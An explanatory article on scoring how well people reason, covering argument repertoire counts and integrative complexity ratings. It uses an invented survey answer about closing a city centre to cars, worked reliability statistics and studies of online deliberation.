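# Measuring reasoning quality by counting reasons on both sides and scoring integrative complexity

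## What is being measured when researchers score someone's reasons?

Researchers in psychology, political science and education often need to judge how well someone has thought about an issue. One way is to score what the person writes or says about it by fixed rules. Two of the best-known scores are argument repertoire and integrative complexity, neither of which depends on which side the person takes. Argument repertoire is the number of distinct relevant reasons a person can give for their own opinion plus the number they can give for the opposite one. Integrative complexity rates the structure of a passage from 1 to 7, based on whether the writer recognises more than one dimension of the issue, or more than one legitimate perspective on it, and whether the writer connects them.

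Researchers score people's reasons because many questions have no correct answer to check against. For example, people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether a city should ban cars from its centre, because they care about different things. Researchers can still examine how a person holds their view and what they offer in support of it.

Political scientists have also used other criteria to judge opinions. Druckman (2013), in *Pathologies of Studying Public Opinion, Political Communication, and Democratic Responsiveness*, reviews five, including whether an opinion is well informed and whether it fits the person's other opinions, and finds problems with all of them, especially consistency. Druckman and colleagues had shown participants one randomly chosen argument for or against universal health care. Over the next two weeks, some participants saw the same argument again,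 or chose their own reading and picked more of the same. When they saw the opposing argument in the fourth week, they rejected it. Their opinions were firm, but they would have been equally firm in the other direction if the first argument had been for the other side. Druckman proposes that researchers stop grading the substance of opinions and study how people form them, above all whether they are trying to get the answer right. Scoring reasons has a similar aim, but it measures how people form opinions less directly than it appears to, because people also give reasons when they are defending a view they formed long ago.

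An invented example will make the difficulties easier to see. A survey asks Mara whether her city should close its centre to private cars, and invites her to explain her answer in a text box. She writes:

> I think the council should close the city centre to private cars. The air would be cleaner. Children could cross the street safely. Buses would run on time. Shops in the centre could lose customers who drive in from the suburbs.

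Mara gives three reasons for closure and one against. She does not say how much the shops' losses matter compared with cleaner air, or why she still favours closure despite them.

### Text, thinking, ability and preference

A coder who scores this paragraph has only the text, but the people who use the score usually want to know about something else. They may be interested in the thinking Mara did before and while she wrote, or in her lasting ability to reason about the issue, which she would also use at a council meeting next month. Or they may want to know whether she has good grounds for favouring closure. Each of these must be inferred from the text, and one inference can fail while the others hold.

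Mara may have made up her mind years ago, when a driver knocked her down, and mention the air because it sounds more public-spirited. Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data*, discuss a long-standing criticism from psychology and sociology that people's explanations of their own decisions are often rationalisations, put together afterwards from whatever seems reasonable. As evidence on the other side, they cite a project in which an AI interviewer asked 385 people why they did not own stocks. In a follow-up, the factors respondents mentioned predicted their economic behaviour eight months later. Stated reasons are therefore informative, though a reason can predict what someone does without causing it.

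A written answer can also leave out some of the person's thinking. Hobbs and Green (2025) argue in *Categorizing Topics Versus Inferring Attitudes* that people answering an open question start with a general attitude, which is hard to put into words, and then write a narrower statement that is easier to express. Three opponents of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, might write about "free enterprise", the "individual mandate" and "socialism" and mean much the same thing. When the same people answered the same questions at several points in time, narrow hand-coded categories were less stable than the results of a statistical method that Hobbs and Green built to recover the broader attitude. If Mara were asked again in a month, she may well write about noise instead of buses, so a researcher who counts her written reasons is counting only a sample of the reasons she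 has.

The words being scored may also not be the respondent's own. Survey respondents can have a language model write their answers, and Haaland and colleagues warn that tools for detecting such text are often inaccurate. Researchers who score politicians faced a similar problem earlier with speechwriters. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, cite a comparison of Canadian prime ministers' prepared and spontaneous speeches that found no difference in average complexity. They suggest that leaders reject drafts that do not reflect their own level. Survey respondents in a hurry may not be as selective about a chatbot's draft.

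The score is even weaker evidence of lasting ability. Personality psychologists distinguish a trait, which a person carries from one situation to the next, from a state, which varies with the circumstances. Integrative complexity researchers have mostly studied the state. According to Suedfeld and colleagues, time pressure, distraction and fatigue probably all lower the score, and people score higher in writing than in speech. When people took a written complexity test twice, their two scores correlated in the .80s to .90s if the topics came from the same domain, but only in the .40s to .70s if the domains varied. Mara's paragraph is therefore a fair guide to how she would write about traffic next week and a weaker guide to how she would write about immigration. If an AI system helped her write it, the paragraph may be a poor guide to either. In *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025),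 two coders scored what people wrote with AI support and what they wrote after the researchers had taken it away. Only the second score is evidence of what people can do unaided.

The quality of the preference is the hardest to infer from the text. A neighbour who writes only "my daughter has asthma" would score below Mara on any of these measures, but may still hold a preference that fits well with what they care about. Researchers also have no agreed definition of quality. Price and Neijens (1997), in *Opinion Quality in Public-Opinion Research*, found contradictions and ambiguities in what scholars meant by quality in public opinion, and Druckman, sixteen years later, thought that agreement on the substance was out of reach.

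### From a question to a score

The first step is open-ended elicitation, which means asking people to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. That way, the question does not supply the reasons. If the survey had offered "harm to local shops" as a box to tick, Mara could have ticked it even if she had never thought of it.

The drawback is that answers depend on effort, which small things can affect. Haaland and colleagues report that people write more after reading a sentence stating that the question is important, that a larger text box lengthens the answers of some groups, and that people typing on phones tend to write less. If a researcher gives one group a larger box than another, the box, rather than any difference in reasoning, may cause the groups' reasons to differ.

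Asking for reasons on the same screen as the decision gives people less chance to rationalise it afterwards, but it may also make them deliberate more. Druckman reports that just expecting to have to justify an opinion changes how people form it. So asking for reasons is itself a mild treatment, and Mara may have thought of the shops only because someone asked her to explain herself.

The next step is content coding, in which trained coders, usually two or more, score the text by fixed rules. The textbook chapter *Coding the Data* describes the aim as labelling segments of language so that the labels systematically and reliably represent the phenomenon of interest. Researchers write a codebook, train the coders on sample texts, and have them score the rest independently. Where they can, they also hide who wrote each passage and under what conditions. For integrative complexity, Suedfeld and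 colleagues describe training workshops of up to two weeks, at the end of which a coder must reach 85% agreement with an expert, or a correlation of .85.

Intercoder agreement is how often independent coders give the same text the same score. The raw percentage of matching scores overstates the coders' reliability, because two people labelling at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two coders read 100 paragraphs like Mara's and mark whether each one contains a reason against the writer's own view.

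| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 45 | 15 |
| **Coder A: no** | 5 | 35 |

They agree on 80 paragraphs, so observed agreement is 0.80. Coder A says yes 60% of the time and coder B 50% of the time. If each handed out labels at those rates without reading anything, they would both say yes in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of cases and both say no in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, which makes 0.50 by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

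κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If opposing reasons are rare, each coder might say yes to only 15 paragraphs, with 5 of those in common. They still agree on 80 out of 100. But two people who usually say no will often match by chance, so chance agreement rises to 0.745 and kappa falls to about 0.22.

This is a practical problem for integrative complexity, since in most studies using the early written tests the majority of scores fell between 1 and 2. When scores bunch like that, 85% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Correlation can also mislead, because a coder who always scores one point too high correlates perfectly with one who scores correctly. Readers therefore need to know which statistic a study reports. *ReflectEd* (2025), which tested an AI-assisted system for written reflection, gives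 a kappa of 0.84 for coders sorting a subset of the reflections into four levels, after which they settled their disagreements by discussion. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* gives a similar figure of 0.82 for ratings of insightfulness, but this is a rank correlation, so the two can't be compared directly.

Some disagreement between raters may not be error. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* that judgments of argument quality are unavoidably subjective and that one argument may have several valid assessments. This matters more for rating qualities like insightfulness than for checking whether Mara mentioned the shops, which is one attraction of counting reasons.

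### Does the score measure what people take it to measure?

Agreement between coders doesn't show that a score is valid, meaning that it measures what researchers take it to measure. Because there is no answer key, researchers usually test validity indirectly, by checking whether the score correlates with things that should accompany good reasoning. In *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, Cappella, Price and Nir (2002) found that people with higher argument repertoires were more likely to attend online discussion groups during an American presidential election, and more likely to contribute once there. According to the summary of the results in the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Argument repertoire*, high scorers were also better educated, more knowledgeable about politics and more interested in it.

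We would hope for that pattern, but we would also see it if the measure partly picked up people's willingness to type. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer, 1988) used American survey data to test the old worry that open questions measure how articulate people are. Almost everyone answered, and the few who did not seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer such questions. This eases the worry about blank answers, but it doesn't explain why one person who answers gives four reasons and another gives two. Suedfeld and colleagues report that integrative complexity scores rise with the number of words, the length of sentences and the use of long words, but that these account for only a small part of the variation.

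A score's validity also depends on what it is used for. "Three reasons for, one against" accurately describes Mara's text. It is moderate evidence about her thinking and, on its own, very weak evidence of whether she is right to want the cars gone.

### Where the two main measures came from

Integrative complexity began as a theory of personality. In the 1960s psychologists measured how complex a person's thinking was by giving them the opening of a sentence on an important subject, such as authority, and about a minute to write a short essay from it. They assumed at first that complexity was a fairly stable trait. In 1976 Suedfeld and Rank applied the 1 to 7 scale to archival documents and found that researchers could score almost any connected prose, including that of people who would never take a psychologist's test. Tetlock (1984), who had used the method on United States senators, places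 it among the techniques for assessing leaders "at a distance". Much of the later work is about how leaders' complexity changes with circumstances, such as an approaching international crisis.

Argument repertoire came out of research on public opinion and deliberation, and surveys shaped its design. It started from the work of the psychologist Deanna Kuhn, who interviewed people face to face and probed repeatedly to find out whether they could back their explanations with genuine evidence. Survey researchers cannot probe thousands of people like that. Cappella and colleagues kept only the reasons on both sides, so their count ignores whether a reason is accurate, whether evidence supports it and whether the reasons fit together.

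### Why designers of AI reflection aids use these scores

A reflection aid is a tool, here usually an AI system, meant to help people think through their own view without telling them what to conclude. Designers were trying to make online discussion more thoughtful before chatbots could hold a conversation. *Nudge for Deliberativeness* (2020) used interface features for this. Chatbots made the measurement problem more acute. If an aid is neutral, two users may reach opposite opinions and both have been well served, so the designer cannot judge the aid by the opinions its users reach.

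Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* that most earlier studies relied on users' own reports of whether AI helped them, which are easy to collect. But people judge their own understanding poorly, and they tend to think they know how a policy works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Some also fear that people who rely on AI stop reasoning for themselves. Scoring the reasoning people produce seems to address both concerns, and language models have made such scores easy to compute. Li and colleagues had participants talk to a neutral chatbot before a group discussion, then used a language model to score the discussion on the Discourse Quality Index, a coding scheme that covers justification, respect and constructive effort.

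They scored text that people produced after the chatbot was gone, and that choice matters as much as the choice of index. In *Moving Beyond Review* (2026), by contrast, learners wrote reflections on their own experiences while a conversational agent asked them questions. Coders gave one point for discussing why an experience went well and another for discussing reasons it didn't. The rubric and the agent's questions drew on the same reflection strategy, so a learner could earn both points just by answering the agent.

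## How is an argument repertoire counted?

Cappella and colleagues designed argument repertoire for a survey during the 2000 American presidential campaign, and they asked people about the two main parties. According to the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki, respondents first rated each party on a four-point scale from favourable to unfavourable. They then answered two open questions about each party, one on why they felt as they did about it and one on why other people might feel the opposite. Coders gave one point for each relevant reason.

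Coders need the rating to tell own-side reasons from opposite-side ones. "They look after the poor" is an own-side reason if the writer likes the Democrats and an opposite-side reason if the writer doesn't. A four-point scale has no midpoint, so everyone who answers it is assigned a side, and the split between "own" and "opposite" reasons is rather artificial for people who barely lean either way.

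The question about other people makes a big difference to the score. Someone who knows the opposing case well may leave it out when asked only to explain their own view, and a direct question gives them a reason to write it down.

A researcher who adapted the procedure to Mara's city would ask whether she favours closing the centre to cars, why, and why other people might oppose it. Mara was never asked the third question. She gave three reasons for her view and volunteered one against it, the point about the shops, so she scores 3 + 1 = 4. If asked, she might have added disabled drivers and delivery vans, so her score is probably lower than the full procedure would have given her. In *Nudge for Deliberativeness*, 80 participants, nearly all of them students in Singapore, had to give arguments both for and against the government's immigration policy, and they averaged 5.77. Their higher average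 doesn't show that they reason better than Mara, because she wasn't asked for both sides.

### What earns a point

Cappella and colleagues consider a reason relevant if it is one of those "acknowledged in public discourse as plausible reasons". A respondent who says that they like Republicans, or know some, gets no point for it. The standard is what people argue in public, so a coder who doubts that closing a few streets would clean the air still gives Mara a point for saying so.

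The rule favours familiar reasons. If Mara had written that she would be able to hear the cathedral bells again, the coder would have to decide whether anyone argues that in public, so an original reason could score lower than a slogan.

Coders also need a rule for repetition. *Nudge for Deliberativeness* counted only non-redundant arguments, and counted an argument once if a participant gave it under both positions. If Mara had added "and there would be less pollution", she would clearly still have three reasons for closure. "And fewer children would have asthma attacks" is harder to code, because it follows from cleaner air but is also a separate thing to care about. One coder would count it as a new reason and another would not. A codebook can settle such cases with examples, but two studies with different codebooks may get different averages from identical answers.

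A blank, a "don't know" and an "I just do" all score zero because they give no reasons. But a person who left a blank may have had plenty of reasons and just didn't have the patience to write them down, so researchers have to choose between entering a zero and leaving the person out. Suppose 80 people out of 100 give three reasons each and 20 write nothing. The average is 3.0 if the blanks are left out and 2.4 if they count as zeros. If a friendlier survey page then persuaded the 20 to write down the three reasons they already had, the average that includes them would rise from 2.4 to 3.0, although nobody had thought of anything new.

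Cappella and colleagues report that the measure is reliable. In a study with two coders, a doctoral student in communication and a working professional who knew the local debate, *Nudge for Deliberativeness* gives a kappa of 0.84 for arguments in favour of immigration and 0.79 for arguments against. These are good figures, especially since basic kappa treats counts of 5 and 6 as just as complete a disagreement as counts of 0 and 6. But a high kappa for the totals doesn't guarantee that the coders credited the same reasons. Two coders can reach the same total if one splits a reason that the other counts once, but rejects as irrelevant a reason that the other accepts.

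### Who scores high, and who turned up to talk

The data came from the Electronic Dialogue project, which *Citizens Deliberating Online* (Price, 2009) describes in detail. A survey company had recruited households by dialling random telephone numbers and given them free equipment for going online through their televisions, in return for answering surveys. The researchers drew a random sample from this panel. Just over half of those they approached agreed to take part, and 84% of these completed both opening surveys, which left 1,684 people. They resembled the American public fairly well, with slightly too many men and too few nonwhite people, people without a high-school education and people with little interest in politics. Since people with more education or more interest in politics tend to score higher, the sample's average repertoire was probably a little above the country's.

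High scorers also followed the news more closely, talked about politics more, were older and were more committed to their party. Their stronger party commitment suggests that people can know the opposing case well and remain firmly opposed to it. According to the wiki, some high scorers may simply like a debate.

The researchers then randomly chose 915 of the 1,684 to invite to monthly online discussions of the campaign. Another 139 only answered the surveys that went with the discussions, and the rest answered only the surveys at the start and end of the project. Usually 30% to 40% of those invited turned up. Argument repertoire was the strongest predictor of who attended, both in this project and in a later one on health care reform, and it also predicted how much participants wrote. Still, even the best statistical models, some with as many as thirty predictors, accounted for less than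 20% of the variation in attendance in the first project and less than 10% in the second.

Ease of typing might explain part of the link with attendance, because people typed both their survey answers and their contributions to the discussions. But Price found that typing skill had only a small effect on how much people wrote in the discussions, so it probably doesn't explain the whole link. The transcripts are a better reason for caution, because once the researchers accounted for how many words people wrote, only the strength of their opinions was closely related to how many arguments they made. It seems that better-informed people made more arguments mostly by writing more.

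People who attended the discussions had higher repertoire scores afterwards on the issues they had discussed. But the discussions themselves may not have caused the difference, because only the invitations were random, and those who came were already more knowledgeable and better at giving reasons. The researchers therefore used dozens of answers from the opening surveys to estimate each person's propensity score, meaning how likely that person was to attend. They then compared people who came with people who had been about as likely to come but hadn't. Attendance was still associated with a larger repertoire, even after they also adjusted for each person's repertoire at the start.

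I would be more confident in this if it didn't depend on the opening surveys having captured everything that mattered.

People whose interest in the campaign grew in the spring would have been more likely both to attend and to pick up arguments elsewhere, and only a little over half of the original respondents completed the final surveys. The pattern is still plausible. Participants came away with more arguments but at best modest gains in factual knowledge, as they might after listening to one another. Close to 40% of the opinions they expressed came with at least one argument. Nearly all the groups, even those made up entirely of liberals or entirely of conservatives, produced a reasonable balance of arguments for and against.

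### Disagreement in conversation

Price, Cappella and Nir (2002), in *Does Disagreement Contribute to More Deliberative Opinion?*, used the opening surveys of the same 1,684 people to study whether those who encounter more disagreement in everyday political conversations can give more reasons. They looked at the two sides of the repertoire separately.

People who encountered more disagreement were better able to say why others might disagree with them. The claim that they were also better able to give reasons for their own view is weaker. Price and colleagues conclude that disagreement helps people generate reasons in general, but they single out opposing reasons. This makes sense, because people hear opposing reasons when they talk with opponents, whereas they can learn reasons for their own view from friends who share it.

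Price and colleagues write that disagreement "contributes" to this ability, but a cross-sectional survey can't establish that. It measures everything at roughly the same time, so it can't show whether the disagreement or the ability came first. People who already understand the other side may find political arguments less unpleasant and have more of them. They may also be quicker to notice that a colleague disagrees, and the survey relied on people's own reports of disagreement. Or an interest in politics may lead people both to argue and to read. The analysis adjusted for many other variables, including how often people talked about politics, but it could adjust only for what the survey had measured.

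This article and the one that introduced the measure appeared in the same special issue of a journal. Bimber (2002) explains in the issue's introduction, *Political Communication in the 2000 Election*, that taking part in a selective conference replaced the usual peer review. Later work by other researchers is therefore more valuable.

An experiment can deal with the problem of what came first. In *News Quality and Public Opinion*, Van Der Wurff, De Swert and Lecheler (2018) had 557 people read a news item about a local debate on storing carbon dioxide underground. They varied how well the item backed up its arguments and how far it showed the parties working together towards a solution. Their findings suggest that news coverage that did better on these measures would give people larger repertoires. Because the researchers controlled what people read, readers' existing habits are a much less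 likely explanation. But an experiment on news items is weak evidence about conversation, and people who have just read a well-argued article can repeat its arguments without having thought much about them.

Simply telling people to think may have less effect. *Nudge for Deliberativeness* cites a study by Manosevitch in which including a statement about the importance of thinking about issues in news articles had no significant effect on argument repertoire.

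### One total or several counts

Suppose Tomas answers the same survey as Mara and also favours closure. He writes that the air would be cleaner, the streets would be quieter, the city would emit less carbon and the buses would run on time. He gives four reasons for closure and none against.

| Way of counting | Mara | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Separate counts (own side, opposite side) | 3, 1 | 4, 0 |
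| Combined count | 4 | 4 |
| Capped score from 0 to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Distinct themes | 4 | 2 |

The combined count gives them the same score, although only Mara has mentioned anything against her own view. Someone who gave two reasons on each side would also score 4. Comparisons over time have the same problem. If Mara's total rose from 4 to 6, she might have thought of two more reasons against her view or two more in favor of it.

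A combined count can also mostly measure one side. Suppose that in a survey the own-side counts have a standard deviation of 2, the opposite-side counts have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The variance of the total is then 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, and the own-side counts account for 94% of it. A difference only in opposite-side reasons, like the one Price and colleagues emphasise, would be very hard to see in that total.

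Separate counts avoid this with almost no extra work, since coders have to sort the reasons by side anyway. *ArguMentor* (2024), a test of a system that offers users counter-perspectives, reports claims and counter-arguments separately. With the system, the number of claims at least doubled on every topic. The gain in counter-arguments varied much more by topic, from 0.6 times on economics to 2.5 times on social questions, and a single total would have obscured this difference. Researchers can also subtract one count from the other to get a simple myside bias score.

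*How Different, or Different How?* (2026) used a capped score in a study where people discussed with a dialogue system whether hunting should be allowed. Coders scored each written answer from 0 for a bare assertion to 3 for two or more distinct reasons. The score can't distinguish two reasons from seven, but it suits researchers who want to know whether people gave reasons at all, and the cap stops one very talkative person from pulling up the average.

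Mara and Tomas also differ in the range of themes they cover. Three of his four reasons are about the environment, while hers cover the environment, safety, transport and local business. *Quality or Quantity?* (2026), a conference paper by Henri Mütschele and co-authors at the German research institute CAIS and elsewhere, looks at both the number of arguments and their range of themes. They surveyed people in the United States, Spain and Germany about climate action. People who relied on high-quality news, and people who used many kinds of journalism, had broader repertoires. Users of alternative media tended to have more one-sided ones. But theme counts depend heavily on the list of themes. If a codebook combined safety and transport, Mara's count would drop from 4 to 3 for the same text.

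Of these options, separate counts seem the best default. Anyone can add them up later, but nobody can recover them from a published total.

### What the count leaves out

None of these variants accounts for whether a reason is true. In the survey that CAIS describes, users of alternative media also referred more often to climate change denial and conspiracy myths. A myth counts as much as a sound argument if a coder accepts it as a reason that people give in public.

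Cappella and colleagues preferred to test factual knowledge separately, with questions that have right answers, rather than have coders judge whether a reason is correct. Someone who supports the Republicans because their policies favour the poor over the rich, for example, may believe that wealth at the top trickles down. A coder who marked this reason as a mistake could be misjudging it, because a one-line answer doesn't show how the respondent got there.

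The count also doesn't measure how strong a reason is. Mara's reason about children crossing safely earns one point, and so would a remark that the square would look nicer in photographs. Researchers can measure strength, but it takes more work. Brand and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 1,200 people in Britain for reasons for and against their position on one of three divisive topics, and then had people from the opposite side rate them. An argument passed if opponents agreed with it at least as much as with arguments from their own side. A weak caricature of the other side's view should fail that test, but it would earn a point in a plain count as long as it was recognisable.

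Defenders of the plain count can say that its crudeness is a strength, because coders don't have to decide which arguments are good and so their own politics have less chance to affect the scores. The relevance rule still requires some judgment, but less than deciding whether an argument is good. Anyone who disputes a score can reread the answer and point to the reason the coder missed. The method also suits large surveys, where four answers from each of 1,684 people make 6,736 texts. This defence is convincing for comparing large groups who answered the same questions, provided that nothing else has raised one group's counts.

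It works less well for two other omissions, which concern the person more than the argument. One is whether the reasons matter to the person who gives them. The neighbour whose daughter has asthma may care more about that one reason than Mara does about all of hers. A coder could learn this without judging whose argument is better, but would have to ask them both.

The count also leaves out how people weigh their reasons. Suppose Mara had written that the shops would lose some customers, but that she would accept this for the sake of the children's safety. She would still score 3 + 1, because she would have related two of her reasons without adding a new one.

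## How is integrative complexity scored?

Unlike an argument count, an integrative complexity score is higher when people relate their reasons to each other. Scoring it is harder than counting reasons, because coders have to interpret how the ideas in a whole passage fit together.

### From a personality trait to a score for any text

The scale grew out of a theory that the psychologists Schroder, Driver and Streufert published in 1967. Suedfeld and colleagues explain that in an earlier version of the theory, people developed through four stages of increasing complexity, and certain experiences while growing up could leave someone stuck at a lower stage. Schroder, Driver and Streufert replaced the stages with a continuum, which they called conceptual complexity.

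The Paragraph Completion Test asked people to write short essays from openings such as "When I am criticized" or "Rules". Some later versions allowed up to ten minutes for each essay, to measure ability rather than speed. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) reports that complexity as a trait correlates moderately with intelligence, and also with other qualities, including creativity, warmth and narcissism.

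Once researchers began scoring documents, they could follow one person through changing circumstances, so they needed separate terms for the person's stable trait and their state at a given time. Conceptual complexity now usually means the trait, and integrative complexity means the state.

Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general in the American Civil War, illustrates the difference. His integrative complexity was high for most of his adult life. During the war it fell from 4.60 at the battle of Antietam to 1.50 at Spotsylvania, as his army ran short of men and supplies. When he decided to surrender, it rose above its earlier levels and stayed there for the rest of his life. A researcher who had only the Spotsylvania material would have wrongly concluded that Lee was generally a simple thinker.

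In Suedfeld's explanation, the cognitive manager model, complex thinking takes time and effort, so people do more of it on important problems and less when other problems compete for their attention. If that's right, a low score in a survey may mean only that the respondent didn't think the survey was worth the effort.

### Choosing what to score

The standard rules come from *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (Baker-Brown, Ballard and colleagues, 1992), which Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock excerpt. Coders score one idea at a time, usually one paragraph, but they may split a long paragraph that covers two ideas or merge several short ones that share an idea.

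Coders don't score quotations, proverbs or ironic remarks. They also skip pure description, because it doesn't show how the writer judges anything, but a few evaluative words can be enough to make a passage scorable. The University of British Columbia's *Complexity Scoring Guidelines* explain the official scores of 80 practice paragraphs, including one that gets a 1 and is almost entirely an account of events. Coders can score it only because the writer mentions the pope's "graciousness" and "friendly statements", which are evaluations.

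When researchers have plenty of text, they draw at least five paragraphs at random from all the scorable ones a person produced in a given period and average the scores. Five paragraphs with scores of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 give an average of 2.0. For *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, Tetlock used ten paragraphs, averaging about 80 words, from confidential interviews with each of 89 members of Parliament.

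Averaging scores across paragraphs matters because the complexity of a person's writing varies from one paragraph to the next. If a person's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point around their average, a single paragraph's score will typically differ from that average by about 1 point, a mean of five paragraphs by 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, and a mean of ten by about 0.32. Mara's survey answer is one paragraph of 41 words, so her score is a rough guide even to her thinking about traffic, though such errors tend to cancel out when researchers compare hundreds of respondents.

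### The seven levels

| Score | What the passage contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | One way of judging the issue, with everything pointing in the same direction |
| 2 | A hint of a second dimension or perspective, often as a qualification |
| 3 | At least two clearly distinct dimensions or perspectives, with no connection between them |
| 4 | A connection that the writer implies |
| 5 | A connection that the writer states |
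| 6 | A general principle that the writer implies or only partly develops |
| 7 | A general principle that explains how the connections work, and perhaps where they stop holding |

Tetlock illustrates a score of 1 with a statement that the British have been living beyond their means and must tighten their belts, and that nobody in touch with economic reality can deny it.

To reach 3, a writer has to recognise a second dimension or perspective and treat it as legitimate. Mentioning an opposing view only to reject it doesn't count, and neither does describing one event after another, however much changes between them. Further distinctions don't raise the score above 3 unless the writer integrates them. The guidelines give a 3 to one paragraph they describe as a series of differentiations with no integration among them.

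A score of 5 requires integration. The writer can show this by recognising a trade-off between two goals, showing that two causes interact, finding a category that covers both dimensions, or explaining why reasonable people see the same event differently.

A score of 7 also requires a principle that organises such connections. In Tetlock's example, the speaker describes a tension in the government budget between paying for welfare programmes and stimulating private business. The speaker says that no simple rule resolves it, because a lot depends on the state of the pound, the trade balance and unemployment. The government therefore sets different priorities in different years and looks inconsistent.

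Even scores are for passages that point towards the next level without fully reaching it. A typical 2 contains phrases like "there are exceptions" or "it just depends", but doesn't say what the exceptions are or what it depends on. At 4, the reader can see how the writer's dimensions fit together, although the writer hasn't spelled it out. The difference between 4 and 5 therefore depends partly on how explicit the writer is, and a writer who leaves readers to make the connection can lose a point.

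Certain phrases suggest a likely score to coders. "Absolutely" and "everyone agrees" suggest a 1, and "on the other hand" suggests a 3. The manual calls these phrases content flags and warns that they are neither necessary nor sufficient, which is one of the difficulties for software that tries to score complexity automatically. They also mislead trainees. In one practice paragraph, the word "also" in the first sentence makes some trainees think the writer has contrasted two features of something, but the paragraph contains no second feature and none of them can name one.

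### Mara's score

Mara's five sentences are all about closing the city centre, so they make one scorable unit. The first four alone would score a 1 because she gives her opinion and then three bare reasons for it, and under the guidelines a list of reasons for a single opinion doesn't count as differentiation. A practice paragraph illustrates this. It gives several reasons why an island is pleasant, but it gets a 2 only because the writer also qualifies what they say.

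The sentence about the shops raises Mara's paragraph to 3. Lost trade is a drawback of closure, it has nothing to do with air quality or safety, and she states it as plainly as she states the advantages. The paragraph can't score a 4 because she doesn't connect the lost trade to those advantages, or even imply that she has weighed one against the other.

A coder could argue for a 2, because Mara says only that the shops "could" lose customers and doesn't use "but" or "however" to show that she sees this as a point against her view. The University of Maryland's *Predicting Terrorist Attacks by Automating Integrative Complexity* (2017) quotes a passage about enforced retirement as an example of a 2, and that passage also makes a concession. Its writer admits that forcing out long-serving employees is difficult, but introduces the difficulty with "to be sure" and then argues at length that creating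 opportunities for the new generation should have the highest priority. Mara doesn't play down her drawback, and she even ends on it, so 3 is the better score.

### Training coders to agree

Disagreements like this are why the training is long. People can now teach themselves from the manual instead of attending a workshop. The University of British Columbia's *Integrative Complexity Training READ ME!* (2005) tells trainees to score practice sets one at a time, checking their answers after each, and warns that the paragraphs are deliberately problematic. Trainees then take the university's *Integrative Complexity Scoring Test* alone. Its 30 paragraphs range from a writer's complaint about an editor to a statement on nuclear deterrence. To pass, trainees' scores must correlate with the official scores at the level required in the workshops.

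The official scores are also open to dispute. One practice paragraph had an official score of 3 for years, until scorers at a workshop in May 2000 decided that its last sentence hinted at an overarching idea. The guidelines now accept 3 or 4. They accept 4 or 5 for another paragraph, because scorers can legitimately differ about what its author meant. Coders' own opinions can also bias their scoring. For a paragraph that begins with "There is no doubt", the guidelines advise coders who think they see a qualification to check that they aren't reading their own thoughts into the text.

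A trainee can make some of these errors and still pass a test based on correlation. Suppose that ten test paragraphs have official scores of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and that a trainee mistakes every qualification for differentiation and so gives all the 2s a 3. The trainee's scores would still correlate with the official ones at about .94. If half the answers in a survey deserved a 2, this coder's average would be half a point too high. That is a large error on a scale where most survey answers are probably near the bottom, and it would make comparisons with another study's average misleading.

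Using several coders helps. Tetlock used three, and none of them knew the hypotheses or who had made each statement. Their scores correlated at .84 on average, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

### The same conclusion at four levels

Mara could have favoured closure at any level of the scale. Here is a version that scores 1:

> The council should close the city centre to private cars. The air would be cleaner. Children could cross the street safely. Buses would run on time. Everyone who uses the centre would be better off, and there is no good reason to wait.

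All her reasons point the same way, and the last sentence rules out any others. A clearer 3 than her original would be:

> The council should close the city centre to private cars. The air would be cleaner, children could cross the street safely and buses would run on time. On the other hand, shops in the centre would lose customers who drive in from the suburbs, and their owners are right to worry about that.

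Now she has marked the contrast and accepted that the shopkeepers have a point. She still doesn't say what the one has to do with the other. At 5, she does:

> The council should close the city centre to private cars. Children could cross the street safely, but shops in the centre would lose customers who drive in from the suburbs. We can't avoid this conflict, because the cars that make the street dangerous also bring the shops their trade. I would give up some of that trade to make the street safe.

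This version has fewer reasons than the original, since the air and the buses have gone. It scores higher because Mara explains why the two goals conflict and says which she would give up some of. For a 7, she needs a principle that covers more than this one conflict:

> The council should close the city centre to private cars. Safe streets and busy shops conflict only while people need a car to reach the shops, so we should judge any road closure by how else people could get there. If the buses are poor, the shops lose trade, and the council has to choose between trade and safety. But shoppers will switch to buses that are good, and the emptier roads will make those buses faster, so safety and trade start to help each other. Our buses are good, but in a town with poor ones I would want better buses before a closure.

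Here Mara treats the trade-off from the previous version as only a special case and says when it does and doesn't apply. This is what the manual means by a principle that reveals the limits of the connections at level 5.

Her conclusion doesn't affect any of these scores. If she changed the first and last sentences of the third version to oppose closure and accept some danger to protect the shops, it would still score 5. Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, gives the general rule that people can hold any position on any topic at any level of complexity, although in practice those with extreme views tend to score lower. Tetlock gives the example of Karl Marx and Adam Smith, who both argued in highly complex ways for opposite economic systems.

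Length alone doesn't raise the score. The level 7 version is by far the longest because it takes some space to set out a principle and apply it, but Mara could have spent a page on the benefits of closure and still scored 1. Among Tetlock's politicians, the correlation between a paragraph's length and its score was only .16, so length accounted for less than 3% of the variation in scores.

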